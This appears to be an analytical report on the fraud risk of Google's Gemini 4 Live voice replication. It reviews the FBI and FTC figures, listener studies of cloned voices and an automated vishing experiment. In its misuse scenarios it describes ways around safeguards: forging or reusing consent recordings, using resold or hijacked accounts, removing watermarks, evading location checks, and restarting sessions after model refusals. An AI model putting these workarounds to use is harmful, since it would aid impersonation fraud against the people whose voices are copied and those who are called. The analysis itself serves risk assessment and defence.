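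When a scammer impersonates an official, voice cloning helps most if the victim knows the official's voice. Someone pretending to work for the tax office can use any voice, so cloning a particular person's voice adds almost nothing. Cloning is more useful for impersonating a named politician or sheriff, especially to people who have worked with them.

Attacks on voice-based bank login depend most heavily on the cloned voice, because the criminal has to deceive software. Some banks use speaker verification to identify customers by phone, and a good clone can score about as high as the real customer. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) noted reports that cloned voices could get past such systems. Those reports are now old, and they show that an attack is possible but not how often attacks succeed. A bank may also check the caller's number or ask for a code.

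The software can accept a clone that a person would reject. Tang and Groh (2026) suggest in *VIPBench* that banks could add a model trained on human judgments, which might flag a voice that the software matches to the customer but that sounds to people like someone else.

### What the official figures count

The newest US figures on AI and online crime are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers reports from the public to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses).

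The $893 million covers AI-written messages, fake profiles and fake videos as well as cloned voices, and about 71% of it comes from investment scams.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
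| Confidence and romance, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All types, including those not listed | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

In its chapter on AI, the FBI reports just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, its name for false family emergencies, but doesn't make clear whether all of these cases involved AI. Adding AI-related losses from business email compromise and government impersonation brings the total to about $42 million, or 0.2% of all reported losses. Even this total includes scams that used only text. Some investment scams also use copied voices of celebrities and chief executives, but the FBI doesn't separate these from other AI-related investment scams.

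The true losses could be much larger, because many victims don't report the crime and others don't realise that the voice was synthetic. Some victims, though, may mistake a good human mimic for AI. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. But the gap could equally mean that most investment scams still work without AI.

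The figures can't yet show whether the problem is growing. In its tables for people aged 60 and over, the FBI marks AI-related complaints as not recorded in 2023 or 2024, so 2025 appears to be the first year with a comparable count. People in that age group suffered 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, so AI-related crime doesn't appear to be much more concentrated among older people than online crime in general.

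The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, received more than 1 million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year (FTC, 2026). The widely quoted $3.5 billion total includes scams by email and text message as well as by call, so it does not measure losses from voice cloning alone.

Reports of government impersonation rose 40%, which the FTC attributes partly to texts about unpaid road tolls, a scam that doesn't involve voice cloning. Losses to government impersonators rose only about 6%, from $866 million to about $920 million, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). Adding the FTC and FBI totals together could count some crimes twice, because a victim can report the same crime to both.

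The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks AI incidents through news reports. Its *FBI Warns of AI Voice Impersonation Scams Targeting U.S. Officials* (2025) lists press coverage of a campaign against American officials and their contacts. Such a record can confirm that a type of misuse has drawn attention outside the United States. But it counts coverage, not victims or losses, so it can't show whether the American figures are typical of other countries.

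Figures from companies that sell fraud protection need more caution, because these companies have a commercial interest in large numbers. Their surveys may also ask whether people, or anyone they know, have received a call from a cloned voice. Several respondents can then report the same incident, and few can know whether the voice was cloned.

The same caution applies to dramatic single cases. CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026), a blog post from a seller of face recognition software, describes charges against three men over an alleged $129 million fraud involving imitations of executives. This amount is more than four times the losses the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025. CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026) attributes an Italian bank's loss of about €95 million partly to a cloned voice. Both amounts may be correct, but the first comes from charges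 rather than a conviction, and voice cloning may have played only a small part in either scheme.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent case is the impersonation of senior US officials. In May 2025, the FBI publicly warned that impersonators had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials, or their contacts. The impersonators tried to build rapport before gaining access to the targets' personal accounts.

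In December the FBI traced the impersonation of senior U.S. officials back to 2023, CyberScoop reported. By then, the people impersonated included White House and Cabinet officials and members of Congress. The targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances, according to the National Law Review's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025).

The FBI attributes the voices to AI but describes the people behind them only as unknown actors. The targets received voice messages, so they couldn't interrupt or ask questions as they could on a live call. The impersonators wanted sensitive information as well as money, so a figure for financial losses would understate the damage.

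In October 2026, police said that scammers had used AI to clone a sheriff's voice and impersonate him (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*). A cloned voice could help the scammers because some residents may know what their sheriff sounds like. The evidence that AI produced the voice is the police's own account.

The same month, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) described one such scam. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion told Arshad that a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Victims of these calls rarely have a recording, so it is usually hard to prove that the voice was a clone. A sobbing stranger can also sound like someone's daughter, and criminals were faking kidnappings by phone long before voice cloning.

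Other accounts are second-hand. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, one participant described scam calls that used AI-generated voices to fake family emergencies, and said a neighbour had lost $15,000 to one. The loss may well be real, but we can't tell from an interview how the caller made the voice.

### What listeners notice in recorded clips

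Experiments give better evidence of how convincing clones are, because researchers know which voices are real. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with software from ElevenLabs, the company whose tool produced the fake Biden call. They asked 304 people to listen to pairs of clips and judge whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some of the voices were synthetic.

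When comparing a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two real people with similar voices, so listeners weren't answering "same person" every time.

A separate group of 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They knew that some clips were fake and were listening for signs of it. Barrington and colleagues point out that someone answering the phone may pay less attention and be easier to fool.

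Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found an even smaller difference. They made each clone from about four minutes of speech and played sentences from 40 real people and their clones to 50 listeners. The listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a later experiment with 50 people, the figures were 70% and 72%.

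Generic AI voices, which didn't copy a real person, passed as human only about 40% of the time in both experiments. So cloning may make a synthetic voice more believable even to a listener who has never heard the original speaker. But the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which removed possible clues.

In November 2026, Tang and Groh published a much larger test of whether listeners match a clone to its source, using the voices of 100 American public figures. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 people on real, cloned and blended voices. Listeners matched a clone to the real speaker in 59% of judgments. This is much lower than the 83% in the earlier study, but these listeners matched even two recordings of the same real person only 69% of the time.

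| Study and question | Clone | Real voice |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues: same speaker? | 83% yes | 100% yes |
| Tang and Groh: same speaker? | 59% yes | 69% yes |
| Barrington and colleagues: real or AI? | 39% judged real | 67% judged real |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones: human or AI? | 58% judged human | 62% judged human |
| Lavan and colleagues, later test: human or AI? | 70% judged human | 72% judged human |

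The clones scored lower than the real recordings in every row, by 2 to 28 percentage points. But people's voices also vary from day to day, so a small difference may not make a listener suspicious.

Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a mother knows her daughter's voice well. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) describes people who heard a familiar person's cloned voice from an artificial character. They often recognised the person but also pointed out differences from the real voice. But they weren't under pressure, and the character's stiff face may have made them more critical. Familiarity could therefore help a listener notice a bad copy but also make a good one more persuasive.

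In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic voices with scam scripts. They played 16 short clips to 22 people, who correctly sorted only 37.5% of them into human and AI. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so something in the clips probably misled them. The human actors may have sounded artificial when they read out scripted pauses and "ums". The study used only two AI voices and two actors, so the result may not apply to other voices. The AI voices were generic, so the study didn't test imitation of a particular person.

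### What happens in a live call

A caller using a real-time voice model can answer questions, which a recorded clip can't do. Barrington and colleagues tested 30 new listeners in a small follow-up and found a median accuracy of 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. They suggest that people suspicious of a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the conversation going.

This advice is reasonable but less reliable than it sounds. The unscripted clones repeated answers that real people had already given, so the listeners didn't question anyone. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of unscripted speech. A real-time voice model might answer an open question naturally. A question about something only the family knows would be a better test, unless the answer is on social media.

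Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is phishing by voice), tested live automated calls with 240 volunteers. The volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and received fictitious information, some public and some confidential. Each took three calls, and in one of them the caller tried to get a secret, such as a password. The volunteers didn't know that all the callers were software.

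Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52%) gave the caller confidential information. The researchers varied how strongly they warned volunteers beforehand. Of the 60 who received no specific warning, 46 (77%) disclosed confidential information. The most strongly warned group learned that criminals had already targeted the company by phone, and 20 of its 60 members (33%) still did so. Afterwards, 68% of all volunteers rated the conversations as realistic.

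The software used stock voices, so it deceived people without imitating anyone they knew. But the volunteers had no real money or secrets to lose, and people may be less careful when they are playing a role. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether software is better or worse than an experienced criminal at deceiving people. Speech technology has become faster and more natural since 2024, which would probably help an automated caller today.

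None of these experiments tested live conversation in the cloned voice of someone the listener knew, the case most relevant to Gemini 4 Live. Such a call would probably deceive more people than the same call in a stranger's voice, but the published results don't show how many more.

### Defences that don't depend on the voice

Training people to recognize synthetic speech has had little success so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't improve their ability to identify it. The Boston Police Department's *BPD Community Alert*, which passes on an FBI warning, still advises people to listen for glitches in the voice. Hearing a glitch is a good reason to hang up, but a cloned voice may not have any.

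Calling back is a safer check. Gov1 reported that the FBI advises people to verify an unexpected message from an official by calling a number they already know is the official's. A criminal can fake the number shown on an incoming call, but that doesn't normally redirect outgoing calls. If a customer hangs up and dials the number she already has for Ruth, the quality of the cloned voice doesn't matter. If nobody answers, she can try someone else who is likely to know where Ruth is. The check would fail if the criminal had taken over Ruth's phone account.

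The Boston police also recommend agreeing on a family password, as does the professor Arshad interviewed. A voice sample doesn't contain the password, so even a perfect clone wouldn't help a criminal guess it. But people can forget a password when they are frightened, and a caller can claim to be too upset to remember it. So families should agree in advance to hang up and call back if the caller can't give the password. They also need to avoid saying the password before an unexpected caller does.

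LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over and found that they often relied on people they trusted to help them spot scams. The researchers suggest giving younger relatives an active part in this. The focus groups show that such help suits some families, but can't measure how much money it saves.

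A company can apply the same idea by never treating a voice as authorization for a payment. An employee who gets a payment request by phone calls the executive back on a number from the company directory, and a second person approves any large transfer. The rule has to apply to the chief executive too, and staff need to know they won't be punished for delaying a genuine request.

A bank can ask for a second form of proof, such as approval in its app, but it has to choose carefully because some blind people depend on the telephone to prove who they are. Several participants in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* relied on the phone to deal with the US Social Security Administration, and a check that requires a camera could exclude them.

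The automated-call experiment offers some evidence that these habits work. Of the 116 volunteers who kept their secret, 48 deferred the request instead of flatly refusing it. They offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the software's attempt ended there. Stronger warnings made both refusals and deferrals more common. Flat refusals rose from 6 in the least strongly warned group to 25 in the most strongly warned, and deferrals rose from 6 to 15, with 60 people in each group.

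The researchers had told the software not to insist too much, so a human criminal might have argued for longer. They also recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the warnings may not explain the whole difference. The experiment didn't test family passwords or callbacks to a number the volunteer already knew. The main argument for them is that a copied voice gives a criminal neither the password nor control of the real person's phone.

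## Does Google's feature add to the risk?

Criminals were cloning voices long before December 2026. If one of them uses Gemini 4 Live to fake a kidnapping, they might have made the same call with other software anyway. Google's feature adds to the risk only if it leads to more fraud, or more damaging fraud, than there would have been without it.

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. A cloned voice that can hold a conversation deceives people better than a recording.
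2. Google's feature gives offenders something they can't easily get elsewhere.
3. Google's safeguards will fail often enough to matter.

No expert or campaign group appears to have publicly made this argument about Gemini 4 Live by 5 December, and press coverage consisted of launch reports. The model was only three days old, so this is weak evidence that experts are unconcerned.

### Live conversation and recordings

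The first premise, that a live voice clone is more useful to scammers than a recording, is plausible. A mother who hears her daughter say "I've been arrested" will ask where she is, and a recording can't answer. Scammers get around this by playing a few seconds of crying and then having an accomplice take over as a police officer. A live clone makes the accomplice unnecessary. It can also keep the mother on the phone, which stops her from calling her daughter.

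But conversation gives the clone more chances to make a mistake. The model has only the personal details that the scammer put in its instructions, so it may get the name of the family dog wrong. Some scams need only a recording. For example, the people who impersonated senior US officials in 2025 sent voice messages.

Some direct evidence comes from NCC Group, a British security company. In September 2025 it described tests of real-time voice conversion, in which software changes a speaker's voice into someone else's with a delay of about half a second. With its clients' permission, its staff phoned employees using other people's voices and persuaded them to do things such as reset passwords. These demonstrations weren't a controlled experiment, so they don't show how much of the success was due to the voice.

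Live conversation in a cloned voice doesn't require a model like Gemini 4 Live, because a human can supply the words. Seed-VC, a free voice conversion program from 2024, needs a one- to 30-second voice sample and adds a delay of roughly 0.4 seconds, according to its developers. So even if the first premise is true, it is weak evidence that Google's feature adds to the risk. The useful comparison is between an AI caller and a human caller with a converted voice. The human probably improvises better, but the AI can make many calls at once.

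### What offenders can already download

By early 2026, anyone could download a model that copies a voice from a short sample. These three are among the best known:

| Model | Sample | Speed | Licence | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox Turbo (Resemble AI, December 2025) | About 10 seconds | Built for live voice agents | MIT | Watermark, which users can remove |
| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba, January 2026) | 3 seconds | 0.097 seconds to first audio, in Alibaba's tests | Apache 2.0 | None documented |
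| PersonaPlex (Nvidia, January 2026) | Short sample | Live conversation | Nvidia's own, allows commercial use | None documented |

PersonaPlex is closest to Google's feature because it can hold a conversation by itself. The other two are text-to-speech models, so an offender would have to combine one of them with speech recognition and a language model, both of which are also free to download.

None of these models has anything like Google's consent check. The MIT and Apache licences let people use, change and share the software without identifying themselves to the maker. Resemble AI's watermark is on by default, but a user can delete the step in the code that adds it.

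A maker also can't take a downloadable model back. In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that could copy voices, with a built-in spoken disclaimer and watermark. In September it removed the code, saying people had used it in unintended ways. By then others had made copies, and the licence allowed them to share these.

Downloading a model takes more skill than signing up for a service. PersonaPlex needs a powerful graphics card, though people can rent one for a few dollars an hour. It also speaks only English. These obstacles would put off a casual offender more than an organised group.

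### What other companies sell

OpenAI is stricter than Google in several respects. It vets customers, requires a fixed consent sentence, and limits each organisation to 20 voices copied from recordings, while Google allows 200 custom voices per project. OpenAI accepts samples of up to 60 seconds and supports copied voices in GPT-Live only with English accents. Its usage policies prohibit impersonation.

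Someone OpenAI turns away can try other companies. Venice tells customers to upload a short sample, save the voice and generate speech from it. Its service runs on Chatterbox HD, which is related to the downloadable model in the table. Soniox, another speech company, has customers upload a clip of up to 20 seconds, name the voice and confirm. Neither company lists a consent recording among these steps, although either company's terms may require customers to have permission.

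Speechify was easier to misuse until September, when it stopped accepting a typed name and email address as consent. It also restricts cloning by location, which it determines from the IP address that sends the request. When a company's server sends the request, Speechify detects the server's location rather than the speaker's, so an offender could get around the restriction by renting a server in a permitted country.

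The second premise is false if it means that only Google offers live conversation in a copied voice. The capability isn't new at Google either, since developers could already do this with Gemini 3.8 Live or with a chain built on the September text-to-speech models.

### Whether one service makes fraud easier

A tool can still help criminals without doing anything new if it makes an old crime cheaper or easier. In November 2026, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described this pattern in hacking. They reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. They said none of the attacks was novel, but that criminals could now carry them out quickly, persistently and at low cost. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*,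 quoted the officials as saying the tools offered no capability a typical attacker lacked.

Google's feature could do the same for voice fraud. It combines speed, a wide range of languages and reasoning in one service that developers don't have to maintain.

Speed probably matters least, since a well-built chain of separate models can be almost as fast. A scammer can also blame a pause on a bad connection.

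Language support could matter more. Google's September models support over 100 languages, and the more expensive one over 130, while Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS supports ten. A gang that wanted to clone a Bengali speaker's voice would find Bengali on Google's list but not Alibaba's. An offender who speaks Bengali could use voice conversion instead, so Google's wider language support would most help gangs that don't speak their targets' language. Google hasn't said whether replicated voices in Gemini 4 Live work equally well in every language the model supports.

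Better reasoning helps an agent rebook an appointment or look up an order, but a fake kidnapping call needs much less reasoning. In the 2024 experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, automated callers deceived many volunteers using language models that are now very old. Gemini may also refuse to play a kidnapper, and an offender can instead choose a downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

Hackers already seem to make that choice. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said that many groups get good results from older, easily accessible models such as DeepSeek. These models' safeguards "are easy to overcome", he said, and an attacker can start a new session if the model refuses. Hacking and voice fraud are different crimes, but hackers and fraudsters both have a reason to avoid a service whose operator knows who is paying.

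If every company argues that criminals could go elsewhere, then no company is responsible, even though together they have made voice cloning easy. This is a fair objection to the argument, and it is stronger against commercial services, because they could all adopt stricter checks. It is weaker once good models are free to download, because criminals could still use those even if every commercial service closed.

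### Four attempts to misuse the feature

Whether the third premise holds depends on who is trying to get past the safeguards. TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026) supports the claim that replication is limited to Tier 3 projects and requires a check of spoken consent. An AI drafted the article and a person reviewed it, so it is better evidence than the unreviewed article from 赛博工位, though both may rely on the same announcement. The table assumes the check works as it does for the September models.

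| Attempt | Tier 3 requirement | Consent check | SynthID watermark | Most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a clip from social media | Deters many | Stops them, unless they forge a consent recording | No help during the call | Consent check |
| Insider with a colleague's recordings | Company may already qualify | Stops them, unless they can reuse a real consent recording | May help investigators later | Consent check or the company's own access controls |
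| Thief with a hijacked or resold account | Account may already qualify | Stops new voices but not stored ones | Points to Google, not to the thief | Account owner or Google closing the account |
| Firm whose agent lies about who is calling | Firm can qualify | Passes | May help investigators later | The person who gets the call |

#### A stranger with a clip from social media

The stranger has 30 seconds of a student talking in a video and wants to phone her mother, imitating the student's voice. To use Google's feature, he needs a Tier 3 account, which leaves a payment record, and a recording of the student consenting, which she has never made.

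He could forge her consent with other cloning software, and a good forgery might pass the check. But he would then already have a convincing copy of her voice, which he could use for the call. The consent check therefore protects the student better than its error rate suggests, because anyone able to beat it has little reason to use Google's feature. The main exception is someone who wants the feature for the languages it supports, or to make hundreds of calls at once.

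#### An insider with a colleague's recordings

Suppose a dispatcher at Miller Appliance Repair wants to phone the bookkeeper in Ruth's voice and ask for an urgent payment. He has hours of her recorded customer calls, but they could pass as her consent only if Google doesn't check what she says in them.

Ruth has already recorded her consent for the telephone agent, though, and the file may be on the company's server. If Google uses a fixed sentence, the dispatcher could submit that file with a new sample. Google could prevent this by requiring a new phrase for each request, as Speechify does.

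The consent check wouldn't help if the dispatcher can log in to the company's Google project. Ruth's copied voice may already be stored there, and he could then use it without facing the check. The company can reduce this risk by limiting access to the project. It should also log what each employee does there, because Google's records may identify the account but not the person using it. If both measures fail, the bookkeeper can still protect the company by calling Ruth back.

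#### A thief with a hijacked or resold account

The NCSC officials wrote that attackers were combining their hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to AI models through accounts whose terms don't allow resale. The report was about hacking, and Johnson doesn't mention voice fraud. But a scammer could use the same kind of reseller to get access to a Tier 3 account without waiting, building a payment history or giving a real name.

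The consent check still applies when the scammer tries to create a new voice. Voices that the account's owner has already stored are more exposed. When a developer requests a list of voices for the September models, Google puts the project's custom voices first. A scammer who broke into Miller's account could find Ruth's voice there and use it to ask her customers for their card details. He couldn't use the account to imitate a customer's daughter, because nobody has stored her voice.

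OpenAI limits the damage by requiring separate permissions to use a copied voice and to create a new one. A company can give its telephone agent permission only to use copied voices, so someone who steals the agent's key can't add new ones. OpenAI also rejects a consent recording from another project. Developers who use Google's feature can choose a seven-day key instead of storing the voice with Google, but a thief might find that key on the developer's server.

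The owner may notice an unexpected bill, and Google can close the account, but a reseller with many accounts could move the buyer to another one. The watermark wouldn't help much, since at best it would lead investigators to the account's owner, who is also a victim.

#### A firm with a consenting speaker

The last case involves no theft. A firm pays an actor, who sincerely agrees to have his voice copied and records his consent. The firm then has its agent phone people, claiming to call from their bank's fraud department. The firm meets the payment requirement, and its recordings match.

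This breaks Google's policy and is illegal in many countries, but enforcement usually starts only after someone complains. Google says it checks API prompts and responses for abuse, so it might notice the agent's instructions, though a firm could word them to look like ordinary customer service.

The person who gets the call is the best safeguard here. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) recommends making a call yourself, which works however the voice was made. Copying a voice adds almost nothing to this fraud, as with fake calls from the tax office, because a preset voice would work just as well. The case is a reason to worry about AI callers in general, but not about copied voices.

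### How to count the added harm

The safeguards will sometimes fail, so the third premise is partly true. How much that matters depends on what offenders would otherwise have done. In simplified form,

added victims = (calls with Google × success rate with Google) − (calls without × success rate without)

Google hasn't published how many requests its check refuses, and nobody has measured how often scam calls succeed with its feature or with other software. An example with invented numbers can still show how these figures affect the number of victims the feature adds. Suppose 50 offenders get through Google's check and each makes 200 calls, for a total of 10,000. If 2.2% of the calls succeed, there are 220 victims. If 2.0% would have succeeded with other software, there would have been 200 victims without Google's feature, so the feature added 20.

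A news report could correctly describe 220 people as victims of fraud with Google's model, but this would be 11 times the added harm.

If Google's feature let each offender make twice as many calls, there would be 440 victims instead of 200, so the feature would add 240. The number of calls matters far more here than a slightly more convincing voice. But if the offenders could also have made 20,000 calls with a downloadable model, there would have been 400 victims without Google's feature, so the feature would have added 40.

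This is why the second premise is the weakest part of the argument. Google's failures make less difference the more easily offenders can automate calls with other software. Google's feature would add the most harm by helping offenders who can pass its checks but couldn't build an automated caller themselves. Resold accounts are the most likely way for them to get access.

### When honest companies use familiar voices

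Google's feature could also help fraudsters who never use it. If honest companies often use copied voices to call people, a familiar voice becomes weaker evidence that a particular person is on the line.

Suppose Miller's customers used to receive 1,000 calls a year in Ruth's voice, 999 from Ruth and one from a scammer. After the company introduces its agent, 50 of the 1,000 calls come from Ruth, 949 from the agent and one from the scammer. The chance that a call in Ruth's voice is from Ruth has fallen from 99.9% to 5%, but the chance that it is a scam is still 0.1%.

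So the voice is still good evidence that the call comes from Miller, which may be all the customer needs to know. But she could lose a way of noticing a scam, because she used to find it odd if Ruth didn't remember her or spoke a little stiffly, and now she expects both. A scammer could also copy the agent's opening statement that its voice is computer-generated, to explain any flaws in the clone. Telling customers that the voice is artificial is still right, but it doesn't prove who is calling.

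This effect is probably small for family emergency scams. Google doesn't offer voice replication in its consumer products, so few people receive legitimate AI calls in a relative's voice. The effect could grow if personal assistants start making calls in their owners' voices.

The feature may also have a benefit, because people who know that any voice can be copied may stop relying on voices and call back more often to check. They may not do so until they have lost money, though. No study has measured either effect for Gemini 4 Live.

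### Drawing honest users away from unmarked services

Google's feature could reduce risk if it attracts honest customers who would otherwise use services with no consent check or watermark. Those services would lose income, and some might close or tighten their rules. If most honest companies used watermarked voices, a synthetic voice without a watermark would also become more suspicious.

The evidence for this is thin. Speechify's new consent procedure dates from an API version of 13 September, ten days before Google released its text-to-speech models, and the company said it made the change for safety. Speechify ended its old procedure on 23 September, the day of Google's release, but that alone doesn't show that it was responding to competition.

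Google's restrictions also limit the effect. A student making a short film is unlikely to spend $1,000 to reach Tier 3 and may download Chatterbox instead. Even when audio is marked, the mark is of little use to someone answering the phone.

### What replication is good for

People who have lost their speech have the most to gain from voice cloning. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US House of Representatives, addressed the House using a copy of her voice because a brain disease had made it hard for her to speak. ElevenLabs had made the copy from recordings of her earlier speeches.

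For most people in her position, a text-to-speech model is more useful than Gemini 4 Live, because they want to choose their own words. A real-time voice model could still help them speak faster. Someone who types with their eyes may manage ten words a minute, while people usually speak at about 150 in conversation. They could type "not thurs, fri ok" and have the model say, in their voice, "Thursday doesn't work for me, but Friday would be fine." The model might say something they didn't mean, so they would need a quick way to correct it.

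Google's consent check could still exclude some of these people. The Tier 3 requirement is less of a problem, because a charity or software company could qualify and offer the service to many users.

The benefits need the same test as the harms, since people who would benefit also have alternatives. Apple's Personal Voice has let people copy their own voice on an iPhone since 2023. Since 2025 it has needed only ten short phrases, which users have to record while they can still speak clearly. Google's feature offers more languages, which could help people whose language Apple doesn't support but could also help scammers.

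Google doesn't appear to have focused on this use in the December launch. TestingCatalog reports that Aira, which connects blind and low-vision people with human visual interpreters, is testing a prototype of the model's proactive video, not of voice replication.

The commercial benefits are smaller. Ruth's regular customers may prefer a familiar voice, and an actor can earn money from a licensed copy without recording every line. But a preset voice would work just as well for booking a repair. The company mostly gains a familiar voice from replication, which is also what a scammer wants.
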